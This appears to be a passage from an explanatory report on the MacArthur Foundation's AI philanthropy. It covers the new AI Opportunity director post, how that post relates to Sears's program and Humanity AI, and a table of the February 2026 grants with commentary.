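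AI Opportunity is a separate MacArthur program on AI, the economy and work. It will focus on young people in Chicago, AI that communities help to develop, and nonprofits' use of AI, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *AI Opportunity*. In early 2026, the program was still developing its grantmaking strategy and MacArthur was looking for its first director. Applications closed on March 8, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Director, AI Opportunity 8264*, a recruiter's notice. The post has an initial term of five years and a starting salary of $210,100. The director reports to the foundation's managing director for programs, not to Sears. It is unclear whether MacArthur has filled the post.

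The MacArthur Foundation's new director of AI Opportunity is supposed to work closely with Sears. A longer job description, *Director, AI Opportunity*, requires the director to coordinate strategy and public messages with both Technology in the Public Interest and Humanity AI. It also suggests that Sears's job includes helping to plan Humanity AI's pooled fund, the money its members give out together. AI Opportunity and Technology in the Public Interest could easily take an interest in the same product. For example, if a Chicago employer began using AI to match young people with jobs, AI Opportunity might want to expand the service while Sears's program wanted someone to audit it for bias.

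The job description for the AI Opportunity director is the best available guide to what a program director at MacArthur does from day to day, as no similar notice for Sears's own post has turned up. The new director will design the grantmaking strategy, manage a team, oversee active grants and keep in touch with grantees. Directors also write and edit the briefs that explain proposed grants, speak on panels, and work with other funders. Sears's duties are probably similar, although he runs an established program rather than building a new one.

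### The February 2026 grants

In February 2026 the MacArthur Foundation announced $10 million in grants to support Humanity AI's aims. It called the eight grants it listed "representative," but they add up to the full amount.

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI Now Institute | $2 million | Expanding its work on AI and national security |
| Brookings Institution, AI and Emerging Technologies Initiative | $2 million | Helping decision-makers understand AI and write policy |
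| London School of Economics and Political Science | $2 million | A global forum on AI and social science |
| New America | $1 million | International discussions on shared AI challenges, and related work on geopolitics |
| Pulitzer Center | $1 million | Expanding a network of journalists who report on AI's effects |
| Washington Center for Equitable Growth | $1 million | Research and meetings on measuring AI's effects on the economy and workforce |
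| Data & Society Research Institute | $500,000 | Civic engagement and public conversations about AI |
| Human Rights Data Analysis Group, through Community Partners | $500,000 | New AI infrastructure for civil society |

MacArthur described this as "aligned" grantmaking, which appears to mean that it made the grants itself instead of paying them out of Humanity AI's pooled fund. It did not say which of its programs was responsible. Some of the grants fit Sears's strategy well. AI Now and New America together received $3 million for work on national security and geopolitics, one of his exploratory areas, and the Pulitzer Center's network matches the strategy's aim of increasing journalism about AI. The grant to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth is closer to the subject of AI Opportunity. None of the eight grant descriptions mentions auditing AI systems or testing them for safety,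 the main concern of Sears's new strategy.

The HRDAG grant has the clearest connection to Sears, because he had publicly praised the group less than a year earlier. But the foundation quoted only its president, John Palfrey, in the announcement, and there is no evidence that Sears recommended this grant or any of the others.
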